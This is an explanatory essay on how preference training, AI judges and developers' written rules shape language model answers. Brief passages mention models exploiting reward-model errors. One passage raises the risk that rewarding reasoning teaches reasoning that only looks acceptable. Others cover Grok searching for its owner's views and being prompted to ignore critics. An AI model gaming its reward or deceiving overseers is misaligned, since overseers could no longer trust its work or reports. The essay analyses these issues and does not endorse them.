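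The row for evenly split raters is the same at every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds whenever two answers have equal rewards. That often happens with verifiable rewards, where every correct solution gets the same score. A rare correct method then stays as rare, relative to the common one, as it was in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the objective, so better optimization would not prevent it.

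Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. This seems right, since without the penalty, an answer that 51% of raters prefer would get all the probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. Every such answer does keep some, but the amount can be tiny. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, the other keeps about one chance in a million.

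### A third answer on the ballot

The reward model ranks the majority's favorite first when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

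Suppose the raters also see the exaggerated answer that shaved hair grows back three times as thick. All 100 raters rank it last, while 60 rank the expert answer first and 40 rank the popular answer first. The expert answer beats the popular one among 60% of raters and the exaggeration among 100%, so its count is the average, 80%. The popular answer's count is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%, so the expert answer, which the majority prefers, wins.

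If the 40 now rank the expert answer last, below an exaggeration they don't believe, the expert answer's count drops to 60%. The popular answer stays at 70% and takes the lead, even though 60% of raters still prefer the expert answer to each of its rivals. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives the popular answer a lead of about 0.31 points. At β = 0.1 and from a 70:30 start, the expert answer would get about 2% of the probability that the two share. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. Paid contractors have little reason to do so, but an organized group of users with access to a feedback button might.

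Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises high school students on college, and its makers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit because the information is a nuisance, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against it, so preference training removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also caution against simply giving more weight to strong feelings, since this could let a small group with extreme preferences decide.

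When raters' disagreement is just noise that affects all answers alike, Borda count and average benefit rank the answers in the same order. The rankings can differ when there is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that influences the rater's choice but is invisible to the reward model, such as the rater's income or instructions. Anthropic's 2022 data is a clear example because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. The answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

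The mixture affected how reward models handled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of test cases. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end, did so in 13%. A reward model can evidently keep some record of disagreement if it is designed to. The second model was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, at 66% compared with 68%.

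### Raters who like familiar text

So far the raters and the corpus have been separate influences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they partly overlap, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. To model it, they add the reference model's own log-probability to the answer's true merit:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+w\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

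where $w$ is the strength of the bias. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+w/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, training makes the ones the corpus already favored even more likely. Raising their probabilities to the power of 2 and rescaling would turn a 70:30 split into about 84:16, even if no rater cared about the content.

To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer, in which people rate both correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $w$ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base.

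*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $w$ from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate must be divided by the answer's length. With an estimate of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent for two answers of 100 tokens each is about 1.06. Without the length correction, it would be 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. An exponent of 1.06 can still have a considerable effect, because whole answers differ so much in probability.

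Win rates are a safer guide. When two answers were equally correct, the one that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it would win about 59% of the time. The paper also reports an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points in win rate, but this is the difference between being one standard deviation less typical than the rival answer and being one more typical. If a reward model learned the smaller estimate exactly, β = 0.1 would turn the odds ratio of 1.42 into one of 33. If raters were otherwise indifferent, an expert answer that was less typical by one standard deviation would fall from 30% of the model's answers to about 1%.

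There is good evidence that raters are biased toward familiar text, but the size of the bias is less certain. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clear writing, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for good prose. Familiar text also doesn't always express the popular opinion. A "no" in the style of a health website may be more typical than a rambling "yes" from a forum, even if more people would say "yes".

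### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the optimum for a model that can represent any distribution and an optimizer that finds the best one, and real training has neither. Developers also stop training early, partly because models learn to exploit the reward model's errors. This leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the extreme figures in the table. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but object that the target of training is still biased. The objective may also have more terms. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some next-token training on the original corpus into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to limit its decline on standard language tests. This probably pulled the model back towards the corpus in ways the formula doesn't include.

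The narrowing may also happen before training uses any comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two model lines, "Think" and "Instruct", through the same three stages of training. Think lost most of its diversity in SFT, so DPO had little to remove, while Instruct kept more until DPO reduced it sharply. The paper traces early losses to training examples from one or two related "teacher" models, whose narrow range of answers the new model copies.

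SFT can also widen a model's range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before this training, answers from three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents' answers did. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human rate. As Skobelev and colleagues note, more comparisons would not have the same effect in preference training, because they only locate the lopsided optimum more precisely.

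Amplifying the majority's preference is sometimes desirable. Suppose every rater, when judging carefully, would recognize the expert answer as better, but each mistakenly picks the other answer 40% of the time. The comparisons split 60:40, and a model that copied this split would copy the mistakes. Amplifying the majority to 96% recovers the judgment that all the raters share. Slocum and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data is such noise. But the comparisons would look the same if 40% of the raters sincerely preferred the other answer, and the formula would still amplify the majority to 96%.

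### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues object to the KL penalty mainly because it ties together two things that developers may want to set separately. It can be written as

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The other term rewards answers that the reference model finds probable. A developer who raises β to keep more variety also strengthens the pull of the corpus. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the other term. For two answers, the optimum becomes

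$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. In the shaving example, with 60% of raters on the expert side and β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the expert answer's share from 96% to 83%. At α = 1 its share is 58%, close to the raters' own split, and the corpus's lead hardly matters.

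The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens and soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers while preserving their ranking. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Anthropic's data to compare the two methods. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied, but they sometimes included fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning produced varied and mostly readable stories.

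They then paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and outperformed every other sampling method they tried in six. GPT-4o mini, itself a post-trained model, supplied two of the diversity measures, so the scores partly reflect how it rates difference.

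Variety also helped with hard problems. On the most difficult grade-school mathematics questions, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than standard DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium questions, since a model with only a few attempts should use its most promising method. Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on multiple-choice tests. Quality fell when α was very large, and values between ordinary training and exact proportionality worked best.

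Xiao and colleagues aim for exact proportionality by keeping the entropy term and dropping the reference model. Their original version made OPT-1.3B, another small model, produce barely readable text, because the entropy term also rewarded nonsense. They therefore restricted the term to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the best reduction was about 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. The answers also became roughly twice as long, which complicates the comparison because length strongly affects an answer's probability.

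Proportionality has a drawback on factual questions. At α = 1, the model in the shaving example would still tell 42% of users that shaving thickens hair, whereas ordinary preference training would cut this to 4%. Xiao and colleagues want their method to match preferences only where there is no single correct answer. But nobody can tell from a reward model's scores whether a 60:40 split is about a fact or a matter of taste, so someone has to sort the questions before choosing α.

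## AI judges in place of human raters

Preference training works the same way whoever compares the answers, so a developer can use an AI judge, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). But the judge is itself a language model with its own training corpus and post-training. Its verdicts could restore the corpus's influence on the model's answers, reflect the tastes of the raters who shaped the judge, or add errors that neither the people who wrote the corpus nor the raters would have made.

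### How a judge produces labels

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a typical judge prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and gives it a user's question and two answers, labeled A and B. The model has to explain its assessment first, so that the verdict can build on it, and then choose A, B or a tie. Given two travel posts about Hawaii, GPT-4 praised both and chose B because it was more detailed. Developers can also put written rules in the prompt, as constitutional training does.

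The developer uses the judge's verdicts like human raters' choices, either to train a reward model or for DPO. Some judges instead score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5. The developer can also use these scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Many judges favor an answer because of its position. The standard check is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and record a draw if the verdicts conflict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with judges from four older open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Across 194 prompts, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random slips can't explain so high a rate. If a judge independently picks its real favorite with probability $p$ each time, the two verdicts conflict with probability

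$$2p(1-p),$$

which is never more than 50%. Gemma's verdicts conflicted 78.8% of the time, about what one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. Swapping keeps this bias out of the labels, but it turns most of Gemma's verdicts into draws, so the developer pays for two calls and usually learns nothing.

### Cost, consistency and agreement

The most obvious advantage of AI judges is price. Saito and colleagues paid about 5 cents per AI evaluation and estimated that a human evaluation would cost 75 cents, based on three minutes' work at $15 an hour. At these 2023 prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $5,000 with a judge and $75,000 with human raters. Fatigue also doesn't affect a judge, and a developer who changes the instructions can use it to relabel the whole dataset.

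AI judges often agree with human raters. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 matched human verdicts in more than 80% of evaluations. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, though on different material.

High average agreement can hide failures on hard comparisons. Suppose 70% of comparisons are easy, with one answer clearly better, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of these. If it picks at random on the other 30%, its overall agreement is still 81.5%. A developer who wants to replace raters therefore needs to know how well the judge does when the answers are close, or when the better answer looks worse at first.

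### Values from pre-training

The influence of the corpus is easiest to isolate in reward models. They usually start as language models, so researchers can train two on identical comparisons and vary only the starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same comparisons.

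The new study found the same contrast across 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found a matching difference in the answer probabilities of the pre-trained models, before any rater could have influenced them.

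They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third one, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, and an assistant rarely gives them. Still, the result suggests that in the formula for preference training, the corpus enters through the reference model and some of it also enters through the reward.

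It is harder to say whose opinions this favors. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with US survey respondents from 60 demographic groups, using 493 questions on politics, science and personal life. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how close these were to each group's answers. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched.

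The conversion to percentages may partly explain this. If a reward model gives four options nearly equal scores, the percentages all come out near 25%. A group whose members disagree will then seem better represented than one whose members mostly agree, whatever either group believes. People with strong ideologies probably give less varied answers, so they would rank low for this reason alone. Elle also tried prompts that told the models to answer as a member of a given group, but these rarely brought the scores closer to that group's views.

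### Length, lists and flattery

AI judges may also have picked up preferences from earlier raters. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 judge conversations from Anthropic's 2022 data, which includes human choices. GPT-4 usually agreed with the human when the human had chosen the longer answer, but agreement was low when the human had chosen the shorter one, because GPT-4 still tended to pick the longer. The human raters in this dataset also favored long answers, so Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to use length as a shortcut from similar data and exaggerated it, though they leave the question open.

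Long answers are often better, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge that prefers them is biased. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore changed one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs and collected three human judgments per pair.

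The researchers prompted three leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to act as judges. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, but they also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A typical flattering answer began, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

Preference training would magnify this difference. If a judge's labels favored a flattering answer over a plain one 80% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate the plain answer, even if the two had started out equally likely.

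It isn't clear why the prompted judges preferred flattering answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models trained on a large public collection of comparisons, and these chose flattering answers about as often as people did. So training on comparisons doesn't necessarily produce the judges' preference. The prompted judges had all been trained as agreeable assistants, which may have affected how they judged agreeable answers.

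Jargon and vagueness misled the reward models more. For each, the models disagreed with the human majority in over half the pairs. In a sample of their training data, answers with jargon had beaten answers without it only 54.4% of the time, so the models seem to have turned a slight preference for jargon into a strong one. The models also chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so this was hardly an error by the standard of human taste.

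Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because when people are nearly indifferent, the majority of three raters is nearly random and even a perfect judge would often disagree with it. The direction of the preferences is better evidence of a real difference. People's choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12 on average), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36).

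Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The reward models' choices then conflicted with people's 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. But for flattery, conflicts rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the new training widened that gap. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether human taste is the right standard for flattery.

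### Self-preference

A judge that favors answers from its own model family could be biased, or those answers could be better. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Every family's answers received more support from their own family's judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and accounting for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce this advantage. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers made the Qwen judge seem heavily biased and the Yi judge seem impartial, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

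Other studies find that self-preference varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers even after the researchers controlled for quality, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on a single benchmark. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

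This suggests that judges respond to something in the text. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to text from others. When they accounted for this familiarity, the judge's estimated bias toward its own family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, because well-written text might be both easier to predict and better.

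Saito and colleagues consider self-preference a minor problem for RLAIF because the two answers in a comparison usually come from the same model. This limits favoritism between models, but if judges favor predictable text, they will still favor the more typical of the two answers. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of typicality bias in human raters, and it makes common answers even more common. If the judge is from the same family as the model in training, the same answers would presumably be typical for both.

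### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI judges on a task without an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher, after discussion, scored at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. They estimate that other experts would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

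The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because a guessing model's score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically reach about 60%. In Fable 5's favor, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model gained from extra reasoning in both formats.

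Some of the errors arose because the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Changing the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

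*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured models' research judgment by the results of experiments they designed for eight AI research problems. A separate coding model ran the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, though the estimate is uncertain (1.15 to 4.37). So models can have good research judgment and still fail to predict what researchers like. But Sherburn's models could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge that reads two proposals gets no such feedback.

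### Many calls to one judge

AI judges are cheap to run, so a developer might ask the same one 101 times and take the majority verdict. Condorcet's theorem doesn't show that this verdict is nearly certain to be right, because the theorem requires independent voters and these votes all come from one judge.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to an AI judge removes its random errors but not its misconceptions. Suppose a judge has learned the right view on 80% of questions and a misconception on the other 20%, and gives the right verdict 90% of the time on the first kind and 10% of the time on the second. A single call is then right 74% of the time. If 101 independent voters were each right 74% of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong. The majority of 101 calls to this judge is right only 80% of the time, because the calls share the same misconceptions. If the judge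 has learned that shaving thickens hair, its occasional correct verdicts on that question will nearly always be outvoted.

The correlation between two calls in this example is about 0.53. Any number of calls would therefore count as fewer than two independent votes under the formula for correlated voters. The quirks of forty raters may partly cancel out, but a judge's misconception affects every label where it is relevant.

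A panel of different models should do better, and Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work in which diverse panels outperformed single judges. The gain may be small, because models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's answers. Awuni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli, according to whose title nine judges amount to "two effective votes". By the same formula, this would mean a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Results also depend on which models are on the panel. When one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

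How independent an AI judge needs to be depends on what the developer uses its verdicts for. In Coyne's terms, a judge that only extends the developer's own judgment needs no second opinion if it applies the developer's standards reliably. If its verdicts are meant as evidence about facts, shared errors are a serious weakness. Coyne also thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public. An AI judge cannot meet that condition, however many times the developer runs it.

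## Written rules and the developers who set them

Human and AI judges need some idea of which answers to prefer, and developers increasingly write this down. Fewer people write these rules than rate answers, but a single sentence in the rules can affect thousands of comparisons. How closely a model's answers follow that sentence depends on who applies it and when.

### How a rule reaches an answer

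Instructions to raters are the oldest way for developers' written rules to shape a model's answers. They can clear up confusion but also introduce bias. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites evidence that a dataset creator's instructions may influence raters in ways that make the resulting model look better than it is. When the instructions are vague, raters fall back on what they know. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, where raters without detailed guidance on self-harm might favor answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is little use to someone in another country.

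In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced raters with written principles for judgments about harm. In the first of the method's two stages, researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and ask it for something harmful, such as help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model complies and names an app. The researchers then show it a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and ask it to criticize and rewrite its answer. The new answer describes the hacking as an invasion of the neighbor's privacy. After several rounds, the researchers use the revised answers for SFT, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful.

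In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI judge reads one of the principles and both answers, labeled A and B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. A reward model is trained on these probabilities and on human comparisons of helpfulness, so human raters still decide what counts as helpful. Reinforcement learning then follows as usual.

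When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic got better behavior by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. Even a 60% label can have a large effect, because preference training with a small β amplifies it as it would a 60:40 split among raters.

The researchers acknowledged that they chose the 16 principles in a rather ad hoc way. Most were short requests to pick the less harmful or less toxic answer, so the judge had to rely on its own training to recognize harm. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a document of more than 20,000 words. It uses this document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

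Rule-based rewards leave the judge less to interpret. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's safety policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it is judgmental towards the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{help}}(y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(y).$$

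The first term is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that answers in line with the policy score higher than others. On a measure that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings.

Mu and colleagues used the method for safety, but the same sum could also determine a model's answer to a factual question. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to the shaving question 70% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer "yes". At β = 0.1, preference training leaves the expert answer with a probability of 0.7%. If the sum also includes a statement that the answer agrees with the scientific consensus, and the language model always judges that statement correctly, then whoever sets the statement's weight decides whether the model favors the raters'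 answer or the dermatologists'. A weight of 0.5 raises the expert answer's probability to 52%, and a weight of 1 raises it to 99.4%.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models, teaches a model the text of the rules. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) first gave a model the relevant policy with each prompt, and the model wrote its reasoning about the policy before answering. A judge with access to the policy filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge saw the final answers but not the reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning too might have taught the model to write reasoning that merely looked acceptable.

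A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's message. Unlike the other routes, it does not change the model's weights, and it influences the answer in the same way as any other context. An instruction to follow medical consensus can affect an assistant much as a textbook heading affects a base model. The company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and removing an instruction usually restores the earlier behavior.

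### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long account of how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current edition of its account, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

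OpenAI uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both. OpenAI wants its models to follow this order "even when some people might disagree with the result", and does not want them to pursue the company's mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative.

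Earlier editions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave more specific rules for disputed topics. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly, explain how much support each has, and give each attention in proportion. It also ranked answers to uncertain questions from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. These rules probably still apply in substance, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

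Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer to cultivate good judgment, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and an unexplained rule may generalize badly. They want Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They also don't want Claude to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice".

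Claude's developers want people across the political spectrum to regard it as fair on political and social topics. By default, it should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid giving unsolicited opinions. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but stay factually accurate even when the facts are politically sensitive. The developers want this partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so, and could make opinions more alike.

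### Three kinds of question

On shaving, both companies' rules favor the dermatologists' answer, since the question is factual and the evidence clearly supports it. But neither document contains that answer, so the model must already have learned it from the corpus. Most authors who discuss the question may write "yes", while nearly all those who report what dermatologists think write "no". A rule in favor of evidence can still change the model's answer by leading it to follow the second group. The rule would fail on a question where the corpus was also wrong about what the experts believe.

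Anthropic's rule differs slightly from a rule to follow expert consensus, because it lets Claude depart from outdated advice that an official body keeps repeating. This could correct experts' mistakes, but it relies heavily on the model's own assessment of the evidence, which comes from its training corpus and post-training.

Under the developers' written rules, a model should generally describe both positions on whether abortion should be legal and endorse neither, and any medical claims it makes must still be accurate. Preference training alone could instead lead a model to answer almost every time with the view that a modest majority of raters held. At Anthropic, balance is only a default, and businesses that build on Claude can turn it off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

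Someone first has to decide that a question is contested. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, about the February 2025 edition, gives climate policy as an example of a question on which the model should present both economic and environmental arguments. The public is also divided over whether humans are warming the climate, but climate scientists are not, so balancing the two sides of that question would mislead people. Anthropic's condition that empirical consensus must be lacking excludes this case. Moral consensus is harder to judge, because Askell and colleagues do not specify whose agreement counts or how much is enough.

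Experts disagree on the third kind of question. For example, researchers variously explain the extinction of the Neanderthals by competition with modern humans, a changing climate, and small, inbred populations. Both companies would want a model to present the main explanations and say how uncertain it is about them. OpenAI's 2025 rule adds that each explanation should get attention in proportion to its support, but someone still has to estimate that support. A model might base its estimate on the corpus, where popular books and news stories may outweigh journal articles, or on the summaries that raters and AI judges happened to prefer. The written rule therefore determines the form of the answer to this kind of question, but most of the content still comes from the corpus and the raters.

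### When an instruction changed the answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided several clear cases in 2025 with its assistant Grok. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It then began to publish Grok's system prompts.

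In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, and said the underlying language model was not to blame. The instructions plausibly triggered the posts, but they didn't contain the remarks, so the model must have learned how to write them from its training.

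In September 2025, *The New York Times* tested the effect of the prompts more systematically by putting political survey questions to Grok under successive versions of the system prompt. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. So a few sentences in the prompt could shift many answers at once, though not always in the direction the company seemed to want.

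Some of Grok's deference to its owner, Elon Musk, arose without explicit instruction. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison and others noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it should look for the views of the company or of Musk. The company then changed the prompt to stop this, using an instruction to counteract a habit from training.

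DeepSeek R1 offers better evidence of changes in the weights. DeepSeek released the weights, so people could run the model on their own machines without the website's filters and prompts. The model still refused to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or gave the Chinese government's line. In February 2025 Perplexity, a US search company, removed much of this behavior by training the model further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that China censors. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the original behavior came from deliberate post-training and how much from the Chinese web pages in the corpus.

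Developers also announce such changes as improvements. Meta reported in April 2025 that its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This could be a correction or a new bias, depending on how one thinks an assistant should handle such prompts, and Meta made that decision without asking the public.

### Governments as authors of rules

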